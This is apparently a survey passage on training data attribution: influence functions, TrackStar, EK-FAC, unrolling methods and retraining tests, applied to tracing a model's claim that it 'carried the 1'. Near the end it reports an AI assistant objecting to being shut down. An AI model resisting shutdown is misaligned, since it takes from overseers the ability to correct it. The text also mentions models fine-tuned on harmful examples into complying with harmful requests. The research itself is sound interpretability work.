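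The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point. This does not hold for language models, because developers stop training earlier and many settings of the parameters fit the data about equally well. The Hessian may therefore have no inverse. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) deal with this in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* by using the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that never curves downwards, and adding a small positive constant to its diagonal, a step called damping. With a constant of 1, the divisors in the example become 5 and 2, and the scores become 0.4 and 1.

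With this repair, the score estimates how the finished model would shift if it fitted the document a little better while staying close to its current parameters and outputs, rather than what would happen if developers trained the model again from the beginning. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect their method to miss some of the larger changes that happen during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. The two pathways Claude uses to add 36 and 59 are circuits of that type, so the method is poorly suited to finding the documents that caused them to form.

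### What the main methods do about the Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. The main methods differ mostly in what they use instead of the full Hessian.

**Gradient similarity** leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly, so documents A and B would tie. TracIn, an early method of this kind, compares them at several saved points in the training run and adds up the results, weighting each by the size of the training steps at that point. Sindlinger and colleagues use a simpler version that uses only the finished model. It needs the least computation of the three methods they test, because it doesn't require a preliminary pass through the data to estimate curvature. When Anders and colleagues left out the Hessian and ranked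 documents by raw gradients, the overlap with BM25's top 100 fell from 11 percent to 1 percent.

**TrackStar**, Chang and colleagues' method, corrects for curvature with less computation than a full Hessian would need. It first divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size, which the training software has already estimated. It then uses random projection to compress billions of entries into 65,536 numbers, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. In this compressed space, it estimates which directions tend to vary together and reduces their weight. Finally, it scales every gradient to length 1. Without this last step, long and irrelevant passages often rank highly because their gradients are large.

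The compressed gradients can be reused for any number of later queries. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a corpus of 365 million passages, they took up 87 terabytes, or about 240 kilobytes per passage.

TrackStar also reduces the weight of directions that all the queries in a task share. For factual questions, this removes the influence of the template, such as "is located in the following country". If all the queries were self-explanations answering "how did you get that?", the correction would suppress documents that teach the general habit of explaining and favour those about carrying. That would help a researcher find the source of the carry, but not find out why the model gives textbook explanations at all.

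**EK-FAC**, which Grosse and colleagues adapted to language models, comes closest to the full Hessian. It treats each layer of the network separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC first approximates that block with two tables of a million entries each, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. This works only if the inputs and the output gradients are roughly independent. To reduce the error, EK-FAC keeps the main directions from these tables but remeasures the curvature along each one from the data.

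Grosse and colleagues used the EK-FAC approximation on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Fitting the approximation takes a lot of compute but happens only once per model. After that, most of the compute goes to calculating a gradient for every document. Doing this for a whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which they put at millions of dollars in 2023, and a naive search would repeat it for every query. They tried selecting 10,000 candidate documents by the words they shared with the query, but warned that this could miss the most interesting cases, where a document is related in meaning but shares few words. They also compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory at once, and compared each document gradient with all of them before discarding it. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the corpus.

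Influence estimates take a lot of computation even for small models. With a model of about 1 billion parameters, Anders and colleagues needed about an hour on 16 V100 graphics processors to score 100,000 documents for one query. Software has since improved. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 processors. But each run scored only 512 training sequences, so the size of the corpus remains a bigger obstacle than the size of the model.

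One of Grosse and colleagues' shortcuts is a particular concern for self-explanations. They computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately, and treated the attention layers as fixed. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this shortcut on a very small model and found that it lowered the accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52, which the paper describes as acceptable. But the attention layers carry information from the sum to the explanation. If some training documents had taught the model to use its earlier computation when explaining itself, much of their influence might pass through the attention parameters, which the shortcut ignores.

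### Following the training run

Unrolling methods treat training as a long chain of small updates, without assuming that it reached a lowest point, and calculate how a change to one document's weight would pass through all the later updates. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), which introduced a method called SOURCE, points out that unrolling can therefore account for the size of the training steps, the optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into updates) and when the document appeared in training.

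The two-parameter example shows why timing matters. Suppose each training step moves the parameters by 0.1 times the gradient. Document A nudges the first parameter, where the curvature is 4, so each later step undoes 0.1 × 4 = 40 percent of what remains of the nudge. Document B nudges the second parameter, where the curvature is 1, so each later step undoes only 10 percent. After ten steps, 0.6¹⁰, or less than 1 percent, of document A's nudge remains, compared with 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of document B's.

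This also helps explain the inverse Hessian. If the model saw both documents at every step of a very long run, what remained of the nudges would add up to 1/4 of the gradient for the first parameter and 1 times the gradient for the second, which are the factors in the table. The ordinary influence function gives a document the same score whether the model saw it in the first week of training or the last. This could be misleading for a self-explanation, because the dialogues that teach an assistant how to talk about itself usually come at the end of training.

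Calculating the effect of every update exactly takes a lot of computation. SOURCE avoids most of it by dividing the training run into a few segments. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that SOURCE assumes the gradients and curvature behave the same way throughout each segment, so it can handle many updates in one calculation.

*MAGIC* (2025) instead calculates the effect exactly, and its predictions of how outputs change with the training data are nearly perfect on standard measures. It needs the model's state at every training step, and storing all of these would take far too much space. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose training data for robots, describes how the software avoids this by saving the model only at intervals and repeating the updates from the last saved point to recover any state in between.

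For now, MAGIC and SOURCE are hard to use on explanations. Sindlinger and colleagues left both out of their comparison because neither scales well to many queries, and an auditor would need many queries to draw general conclusions about a model's explanations. Replaying a training run also requires the original data in the original order, which usually only the developer has.

### Choosing the query

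All these methods find sources for whatever text the researcher chooses as the query, so a badly chosen query can return sources for text the researcher didn't mean to trace. Grosse and colleagues split each query into a prompt and a completion, and score only the completion, given the prompt. For Claude's explanation, the prompt should contain the sum, the answer 95 and the request to explain it, and the completion should contain only the explanation. If the researcher also scored the 95, the results would mix documents that influenced how the model adds with documents that influenced how it talks about adding. Anders and colleagues scored the prompt and the response together. This made their comparison with BM25 fair, because BM25 searched for the words of both, but it would not isolate the sources of the explanation.

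A document's influence on the explanation is the sum of its influence on each token (before any scaling of the gradients), because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Most of the total could come from words like "I added the", which reveal little about the method. To avoid this, the researcher could score only "carried the 1" and move everything before it into the prompt.

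That creates a different problem, because "carried the 1" is almost inevitable once the model has written that it added the ones and got 15. When a token's probability is close to 1, its gradient is close to zero, so the trace has little signal to use. It would be better to score the words that commit the explanation to the school method, when other explanations are still possible.

An influence contrast deals with both problems. The researcher scores a document's influence on the actual explanation, scores its influence on a rival explanation after the same prompt, and subtracts the second score from the first. The rival should be true to the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues found. For example:

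- Actual claim: "I added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens."
- Rival claim: "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit."

The model does not need to have written the rival claim, because the formula works for any text to which the model gives a probability. The contrast is the document's influence on the log of the ratio between the two claims' probabilities. It therefore measures whether the document makes one claim more likely relative to the other, and any effect that changes both probabilities by the same factor cancels out.

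Suppose the actual claim has the query gradient (1, 2) from the earlier example and the rival has the gradient (1, 0). Document A, which might be a page of friendly answers to homework questions, has an influence of 0.5 on both claims, so its contrast is 0. Document B, which might be a lesson on carrying, has an influence of 2 on the actual claim and 0 on the rival, so its contrast is 2.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested contrasts of this kind with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For some types of grammar, such as "there are few cars" against "there are all cars", scoring the correct sentence alone gave similar results. For others, such as "the boy hurt himself" against "the boy hurt herself", the contrast was essential to find relevant training sentences. Their pairs differed by as little as one word, but two descriptions of how to add also differ in length, vocabulary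 and familiarity, and some of these differences will affect the contrast. A researcher could reduce this effect by writing several versions of each claim and averaging the results.

The choice of rival also affects which documents the trace finds. Contrasting "carried the 1" with "regrouped the 1" would find documents that favour one name for the school method over another. Only the second of two possible contrasts helps show whether the explanation is recycled, because it would find documents that favour the school method itself over making an estimate and working out the last digit.

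EK-FAC scores can be broken down by token to help identify which part of each ranked document matters. This might show whether a forum post is influential because of its sentence about carrying or because it begins by answering a question. Grosse and colleagues advise using the breakdown only as a rough guide, since the gradient at each token also reflects the text before and after it.

### Explanations with no single source document

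Attribution methods always return a ranking, even if no particular document is responsible for the output. For example, if 10,000 arithmetic lessons in the corpus teach carrying, removing any one of them would hardly change the model's explanation, although removing all of them might change it completely. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes influence as typically spread over many documents, with a small fraction of the data accounting for most of it and each document contributing little. Adding up the scores of all the arithmetic lessons would make more sense than inspecting the top one. But the formula is based on tiny changes in each document's weight, so the sum may be a poor guide to the effect of removing all the lessons at once.

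Behaviour that comes from reward is harder to trace. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the answers that receive high rewards more probable. Suppose raters preferred explanations that sounded like a patient teacher. The model might come to say "carried the 1" more often, even though nobody had added a document containing those words, because of the scores its own attempts received. A search of the pretraining corpus would find plenty of textbooks that contain the phrase, but not the reason the model now uses it more.

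The best-known influence results don't cover post-training. Grosse and colleagues traced an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. The assistant had been post-trained, but they computed the influences on a model that had only been pretrained. The same procedure applied to Claude's explanation could find textbooks, but not the effect of a post-training dialogue or a reward. Newer tools can examine the later stages. For example, the dattri-LLM software can record the gradient of each training example during reinforcement learning. The trace could then lead to an attempt that the model itself had written, and the researcher would still have to ask why the model wrote it and why it earned a high reward.

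Explanations can also come from other models. Developers often train models on text written by other models, and chatbot answers are now common on the web. If an older chatbot had often told users that it carried the 1, a newer model could learn the sentence from those conversations. Even a perfect trace would then end at a chatbot transcript, because attribution covers only the newer model's training data. The older model might only have been repeating a textbook, even though the transcript would look like good evidence that the newer model had learned to talk about itself from a machine's reports about itself. To check, the researcher would have to trace the older model's explanation through that model's training data, which may no longer be available.

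## How reliable attribution is for large language models

An attribution method ranks training documents for any query, so if a model says it "carried the 1", a list of arithmetic lessons would look convincing whether or not those lessons influenced the explanation. The most direct check is to retrain the model without the listed documents and see whether it still writes the same words. Researchers have run checks like this on small models, and the results are better evidence about groups of documents than about any single document.

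### Assumptions that large models break

The influence formula is supposed to predict the leave-one-out effect, but its derivation relies on conditions that hold for simple statistical models and not for large networks.

Attribution requires training to end at a minimum of the average loss, but developers stop earlier, so further training would change the parameters even if nobody removed a document.

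The loss also has to curve upwards in every direction around that minimum. In a large network, it is nearly flat in many directions and curves downwards in some. The inverse Hessian inflates scores along the flat directions and reverses their sign along the downward ones. In the earlier two-parameter example, document B scored 2 because the loss had a curvature of 1 along the second parameter. It would score 2,000 with a curvature of 0.001 and −2 with a curvature of −1. The negative score would wrongly imply that a lesson on carrying made the model less likely to mention carrying.

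Attribution also requires a stable leave-one-out effect to predict. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that this effect is highly sensitive to randomness in training. Suppose two runs on identical data differ by 1 percent in the probability they give to "carried the 1", and a single lesson changes that probability by a millionth. Comparing one run with the lesson to one without it would then measure almost only noise.

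Tests on neural networks have confirmed these worries. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* reports that existing estimates poorly predict what happens when researchers leave out a training example and retrain the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also says the original formula performs poorly in practice.

### What the scores measure instead

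Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence scores and retraining into five parts. Two are errors of calculation, because the formula treats a curve as a straight line and the software solves the resulting equations only approximately. The other three arise because the formula and the retraining test ask about different things:

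- Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the finished model. The two starting points can lead to different solutions.
- Damping, the small constant that makes the Hessian invertible, holds the parameters close to their finished values. Retraining has no such restraint.
- If the original training stopped early, any further training improves the model in ways that have nothing to do with the missing document.

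Bae and colleagues trained networks on tasks ranging from medical classification to language modelling, then retrained each network 20 times, leaving out a different random training example each time. On every task, the listed differences between influence estimates and retraining contributed more to the mismatch than calculation errors did. For a two-layer transformer trained on newspaper text, stopping training early contributed most.

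They then worked out which question the scores do answer. Instead of minimising the training loss without document z, imagine minimising

(change in outputs on the training data) − (1/n) × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × (distance from the finished parameters)²

The middle term makes the model worse at document z, and the other two penalize any other change. The first term is a Bregman divergence. It measures how far the loss at the new outputs lies above the tangent to the loss curve at the old outputs, so it is never negative and is zero when the outputs stay the same. Without the middle term, the finished model is therefore already at the minimum, no matter when its developers stopped training. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the formula researchers use in practice, with a Gauss-Newton Hessian and damping, gives the exact influence for this modified problem. Bae and colleagues call the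 problem's solution the proximal Bregman response.

The difference is large. Researchers compared predicted and actual changes in test loss under three procedures, using image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. The numbers are correlations, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Trained further from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
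| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are "giving accurate answers to a different question". They argue that these answers are good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples.

It fits self-explanations less well. Whether "carried the 1" is recycled depends partly on what the model would have written if it had learned from different lessons from the start. A high score is some evidence of what it would have written, but the table shows that the score can completely fail to predict this.

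### Removing a property and looking for it again

The most careful test on language models trained from scratch is by Sindlinger and colleagues, who published it in November 2026. Earlier evaluations of pretrained models had mostly checked whether the top documents looked relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues first established that certain sentences had taught the model something, and only then asked whether influence functions could find them. The test has three steps:

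1. Isolate a property in the training data, such as a grammatical pattern, and separate the sentences that contain it from the rest.
2. Train one model on everything and another without those sentences. Keep only the test items that the full model gets right and the other model gets wrong.
3. Compute influence scores for those items in the full model, and count how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contain the property.

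The experiments covered four patterns in English grammar and facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. The models used the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar test used a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and ranked training sentences by their influence contrast.

The best influence method reached the following precision for the largest of the grammar models and for two models tested on facts, with BM25 as the baseline.

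| Property | Example | Top ten that contain it | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
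| Facts, from public-domain and openly licensed text | Paris and France in one sentence | Up to 35% | Worse |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | Paris and France in one sentence | Up to 26% | Worse |

These results are far better than chance, since the methods had to choose from about 5 million sentences. But an auditor who opened the top ten documents for a fact would usually find that most did not state it.

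BM25 gets a perfect score for reflexive pronouns because matching words is enough to pass the test. The two test sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so a contrast based on shared words finds sentences that contain "himself", and almost any such sentence shows the pattern. The same method fails for facts. Contrasting "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" finds sentences that contain "France", whether or not they mention Paris.

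K-FAC was the most consistent of the three influence methods. It is EK-FAC without the extra step that remeasures the curvature, which did not clearly help in these experiments. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and came close to TrackStar on facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest, so correcting for curvature seems worth the computation.

### Documents that are only indirectly relevant

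For grammar, most of the sentences that count as misses in this test are still related to the pattern. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could still help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself", because it links "boy" with a masculine pronoun. For words that need a negative, about 30 percent of the top sentences that did contain the pattern used a different word from the test sentence, such as "anymore" instead of "at all".

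For facts, the top-ranked sentences were relevant in a weaker sense. For the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some of the single mentions may have helped, since a model trained on many sentences about France may answer "France" whenever a question asks for a country. Others look like artefacts. About 22 percent of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these mentioned a correct name. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the step that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

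If the query is a model's explanation that it "carried the 1", some of the top documents might match only the wording, such as a page that uses "carried" in another sense, or only the arithmetic, such as a column of sums with no commentary. An auditor would have to decide which of these documents count as teaching material, and the share of textbooks in the results would depend on that decision.

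For each fact, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names, and for less common names they also removed sentences that mentioned only one. Accuracy after retraining fell surprisingly little on facts that the corpus supported, from 18.8 to 15.1 percent for the first model and from 20.5 to 17.3 percent for the Wikipedia model. Some facts became easier. Removing sentences that mentioned Warsaw, for example, eliminated a wrong answer that had competed with Prague in questions about the Czech Republic. Only 52 facts for the first model and 261 for the Wikipedia model met the condition in step 2, so the precision figures for facts describe an unusual minority.

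Sindlinger and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so they can't say how much their numbers would vary between runs. They also computed influence over only a sample of the corpus, and their filters missed some sentences. They chose properties that plausibly depend on specific examples. A model's habit of explaining a sum in a schoolteacher's words probably depends on a much broader range of text, so these precision figures may well be too high for self-explanations.

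### Earlier failures, and what changed

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. They fine-tuned two models of 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A few harmful examples were enough to make the models comply with most harmful requests, so the harmful examples should have ranked highest when the researchers traced a harmful answer back to the training data.

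Three influence methods ranked a harmful training example first for at least 92 percent of Llama 2's answers when half of the examples were harmful, but for only 0.1 to 7.3 percent when 8 percent of the examples were harmful. Two of the methods traced instructions for insider trading to a simple explanation of linear regression. Just comparing the model's internal representations of the texts gave the right result about 98 percent of the time.

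Li and colleagues gave three reasons for the failure: the approximations to the inverse Hessian were crude, fine-tuning might not have converged, and a change in parameters need not change behaviour. They considered the last reason the most fundamental, but it seems overstated. The influence score multiplies the shift in parameters by the query gradient, so a shift that doesn't affect the query's probability adds nothing to the score, at least for small shifts.

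Later work points to more ordinary problems. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares attribution methods with simple baselines on several practical tasks. One task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Methods that scaled gradients to the same length consistently beat those that did not, including the benchmark's version of EK-FAC. None of the methods that Li and colleagues tested includes this scaling in its definition, so documents with large gradients may have ranked above the relevant ones.

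The benchmark also casts doubt on the rival method that had done so well, comparing internal representations. Its basic version scored 0.989 out of 1 for Llama 3.1-8B, but the score fell to 0.585 when Jiao and colleagues added conversations in which the assistant refused a harmful request. These conversations look like the unsafe examples but teach the model the opposite behaviour. Gradient methods also did worse (LESS, one of the better ones, fell from 0.627 to 0.372), while the score for WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise unsafe text, barely changed. The 2024 experiment had no such lookalikes, so part of the 98 percent may just reflect how different harmful instructions look from ordinary ones.

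This confusion between style and content would be a serious problem when tracing a self-explanation. A forum answer that explains how to subtract has the same tone and layout as one about carrying. If a method ranks both highly, the trace may show where the model learned to sound like a tutor rather than where it learned to claim that it carried the 1.

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) taught a model facts it did not know, then tried to trace those facts to the examples it had learned them from. BM25 beat gradient methods and comparisons of internal representations. One problem was saturation. If a model had already nearly learned a fact, the new examples hardly changed it, so an influence method had little to detect.

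Jiao and colleagues suspected that such tests favoured BM25 because the question and the supporting passage shared so many words. To reduce this overlap, they replaced names in the passages with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. For Llama 3.2-1B, BM25 then found 24 percent of the supporting passages in its top 50, while the best gradient method found 58 percent. Comparing internal representations, which takes less compute, found 55 percent, and for an 8-billion-parameter model it performed almost the same as the best gradient method. No method was best on every task in the benchmark.

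### Errors in following the training run

Unrolling methods do not assume that training reached a minimum, but they have their own errors. Deng, Hu and colleagues measured these errors in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026), using a stricter test than ordinary retraining. They replayed the same run with the same batches in the same order, but left one example out of one step. This removes most of the randomness that makes the leave-one-out effect unstable.

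The largest avoidable error in the attribution methods examined came from assuming the wrong optimizer. The methods assume plain gradient descent, in which each update depends only on the current gradient. Developers almost always use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to adjust the size of each parameter's step. A training example therefore affects later updates through those averages as well as through the parameters.

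Deng and colleagues derived a version that follows AdamW and compared its ranking of examples with the ranking from the replayed runs. For GPT-2, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried. For Llama 3.2-1B, the largest model in the study, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

Much of the remaining error comes from using a linear approximation for each update. This error grows with the learning rate, because larger steps move further from the point where the approximation is accurate, and with the number of steps after the example, because errors accumulate. Near the end of a run, the corrected method ranked examples almost perfectly.

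If that holds for larger models, an auditor can trace data seen late in training more reliably than data seen early. For example, a model that says it carried the 1 may have learned to say so from a post-training dialogue, or from an arithmetic textbook it saw hundreds of thousands of steps earlier. The textbook's score would probably be much noisier, so comparing the two scores would be a poor way to decide which one the explanation came from.

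### Different methods give different rankings

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) measured how often 12 attribution methods agree. Agreement matters because, when retraining a model is too expensive, people may run several methods and trust the documents on which they agree. The methods came from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, a separate text-embedding model and shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and used each method to score 1,000 random documents.

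Agreement was fairly high within a family of methods and low between families, and the choice of model made little difference. One measure tests whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method will rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Within a family, accuracy was often above 75 percent. Between families, it exceeded 65 percent only when methods based on shared words and methods based on embeddings were used to predict each other.

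Reading some of the results helped explain why. BM25 often picked documents because they shared a standard instruction or prompt template. Gradient methods relied more on a document's structure, and for mathematics and code their closest matches often broke a problem into steps in the same way. Among examples not directly about solving tasks, they sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff date. In both, an assistant describes its own limits, which suggests that a gradient method might also group self-explanations by their form, regardless of how the model says it reached its answer.

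Low agreement doesn't show which method is wrong. Each family of methods may pick up something real, and Schoenegger and Roth suggest combining them. They also warn that someone could try several methods and report the one that supports a desired conclusion. A company that wanted its model's explanations to look like genuine reports would have an incentive to do this, as would a critic who wanted to trace those explanations to textbooks. Choosing the method before seeing the results would make the trace more credible.

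### Attribution decay

All of these tests assume that there are particular documents to find, but for some outputs there may be none. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, August 2026) reports that the more data an image generator has learned from, the less any one item affects what it produces. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay.

Dai and Gifford measured how much a generated image could change if they left out any one unit of the training data. Retraining would require a new model for every unit, so they built generators from several components and trained each component on a different part of the data. Removing every component trained on a given image removes all of that image's influence on the generator.

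With four components, for example, there are six ways to choose two, so six images can each go to a different pair. If image A went to components 1 and 2, deleting those two leaves a generator that was not trained on A. Every other image went to component 3, 4 or both, so the remaining components still cover them all. This takes four training runs instead of six. The saving grows quickly with more components, and 20 would be enough for 184,756 images.

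They built 24 such generators, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images. As the training set grew, the largest change they could cause by leaving out one unit of training data shrank roughly as a power law. The trend was clear when they measured the change in pixels and looser when they measured the change in meaning. It also held when a unit was every picture of one person or every work by one artist.

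Dai and Gifford tested an image generator trained on 50,000 artworks. The closest match to one of its images was an 18th-century view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones. When they removed all of Jones's works from the training data and generated the image again from the same random noise, it was largely the same. In a generator trained on only 1,336 works, removing the works of the artist behind the closest match changed the image significantly.

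Dai and Gifford found that removing data had less effect as the dataset grew, even when they removed the same share each time. They divided the data into 96 random units and always removed one, so the fact that one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset can't fully explain the trend. They also trained 1,282 ordinary models, most of them with one image missing, and found the same trend between 256 and 1,024 images.

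Their explanation is that when many images carry the same information, the model can lose any of them and still learn it from the rest. This is a conjecture, as is their suggestion that other types of model will behave the same way because the redundancy is in the data. But the explanation very likely applies to a phrase like "carried the 1", which appears in many lessons, worksheets and forum answers. A language model might know a rare fact, such as an obscure date, from only a handful of pages, however, and removing those could well make a difference.

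### One lesson and ten thousand lessons

When training documents are redundant, the effect of one document differs from the effect of many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on n lessons about carrying has probability n/(n + 100) of saying that it carries when it explains its sums, and that its corpus contains 10,000 such lessons.

| Lessons removed | Probability of the carrying explanation |
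|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% |
| 1 | 99.0% (lower by about one ten-thousandth of a percentage point) |
| 5,000 | 98.0% |
| 9,900 | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 0% |

Removing even half of the lessons has almost no effect. Adding up the 10,000 individual effects gives a predicted drop of about 1 percentage point, but removing all the lessons causes a drop of 99. A group with a low total score may therefore still have been important if it contained far more examples than the model needed.

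Bae and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in a real network. The error from treating the curve as a straight line rose sharply as they removed a larger percentage of the training examples. For large groups, there is no good substitute for removing the documents or imitating their removal. *GUDA* imitates removal for image generators. It briefly trains the existing model further to estimate the effect of leaving out a whole group, such as an artistic style.

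Removing "all" the relevant documents is also harder than in the invented example. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences behind a fact, the model often still got the fact right. They also describe an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed every example of a rare construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from the training data. The transformers still learned it, apparently by generalising from related phrases. A model that had never read "carried the 1" might similarly put the phrase together from lessons on subtraction, or from older text that uses different words.

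Influence scores may help to find this indirect evidence. In a study cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, William Dai and colleagues removed sentences that had high influence on a grammatical pattern but did not contain it. This lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. In the DATE-LM benchmark, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe and retraining also made the model safer. The rankings were useful in both cases, even though nobody had shown that any one document was responsible.

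### What this means for tracing an explanation

The evidence gives an auditor more reason to trust "lessons on carrying, taken together, make this explanation more likely" than "the model learned this explanation from that textbook". The first claim resembles one that Sindlinger and colleagues tested. In most combinations of property, method and amount of data, the average influence contrast was higher for sentences with the relevant property than for other sentences. The exceptions included reflexive pronouns under K-FAC, so even an average over a group can mislead.

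Because attribution methods conflate style and content, the group score for lessons on carrying should be compared with the score for equally patient lessons on other methods of adding, not for random web pages. If the two scores are about the same, the trace has probably found the source of the explanation's tone.

It is also unclear how well these findings apply to the models whose explanations people most want to check. The largest model was GPT-2 medium in the retraining test by Sindlinger and colleagues, 1 billion parameters in the replayed runs, and 8 billion in DATE-LM and the study of agreement. Grosse and colleagues computed influence for models of up to 52 billion parameters, but they checked their estimates against approximations that required more compute, not retrained models. None of these studies measured the accuracy of attribution on a frontier model.

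## What influences a model's written reasoning

If models recycle explanations from pedagogical text, that text should also influence the reasoning they write while solving a problem, since explanations and reasoning use much the same vocabulary. Researchers who have traced written reasoning to training data since 2023 have repeatedly found that text showing how to do something is influential, but much of that text is not teaching material.

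### Larger models and more abstract influence

Grosse and colleagues compared the training passages that influenced models of four sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The passages that influenced the smallest model mostly shared words with the query, while those that influenced the largest model were more likely to share the query's ideas.

In their best-known query, the AI assistant objects to being shut down and says that it enjoys living and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the query but had little else to do with it. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had "grown accustomed to existing" under their own authority.

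For the largest model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer called Hal learns that the crew is leaving and says it is sorry they can't stay. The next was about a man close to death in a desert. In a separate search of passages that shared words with the query, the top result was a piece about chronic illness in which parts of the writer's body argue with each other.

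Grosse and colleagues conclude that this kind of role-play comes from imitating similar behaviour in the training text rather than from sophisticated planning. As with carrying, the trace is a reason not to take the reply at face value, but it doesn't show that the assistant's internal state had no effect on the reply.

Mathematics followed the same pattern. One query was a worked solution to a problem about Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For the smallest model, an influential passage came from a legal dispute about the clips that hold up an elevator. For the largest model, the most influential passage solved a trigonometry problem, and the second most influential explained why people's friends tend to have more friends than they do, by totaling and averaging the friends of four girls. Both passages teach by working through an example, as one would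 expect if models learn written reasoning from teaching material.

These examples are hand-picked, but a test with translated queries gives firmer evidence of abstraction. Grosse and colleagues translated the exchange about shutdown into Korean and Turkish and rescored the ten most influential English passages. In the smallest model, these passages had almost no influence on the translated replies. Their influence grew with model size, which shared wording can't explain.

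Because each passage has only a small influence, Anthropic concludes that the models do not seem to be reciting individual passages. The models' explanations could still be recycled from training data. A model could build its account of carrying digits from thousands of lessons without copying any of them, and write the same account regardless of how it had added the numbers.

### Documents that show a procedure

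Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) conducted the most detailed study of written reasoning, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked whether models solve simple mathematical problems by recalling answers or by applying a method learned from many documents.

Ruis and colleagues used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, both trained on the same data. For each model, they used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining passages, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, for their influence on the model's answers to 80 questions. Forty questions asked for a fact, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and the other 40 required reasoning. Both models calculated the slope of a line between two points, the smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one also solved linear equations. The researchers chose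 types of problem that the models solved at least 80 percent of the time.

Each query was the model's whole written answer, including its reasoning. For (7 − 4) × 7, the smaller model wrote that it would start with the expression in parentheses, then calculated 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21.

Ruis and colleagues tested whether models retrieve pieces of remembered solutions or apply a general method. Slope questions with different numbers should depend on different passages if a model retrieves solutions, and on the same passages if it applies a general method. For pairs of questions, they correlated the influence of all 5 million passages on one question with their influence on the other. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a passage's influence on one question strongly predicted its influence on others of the same type. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation.

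Slope questions also look alike, and that alone could produce a correlation. Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with control questions that looked similar to each other but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. They concluded that some of the correlation between reasoning questions came from how the models formatted their steps, but more came from the procedure.

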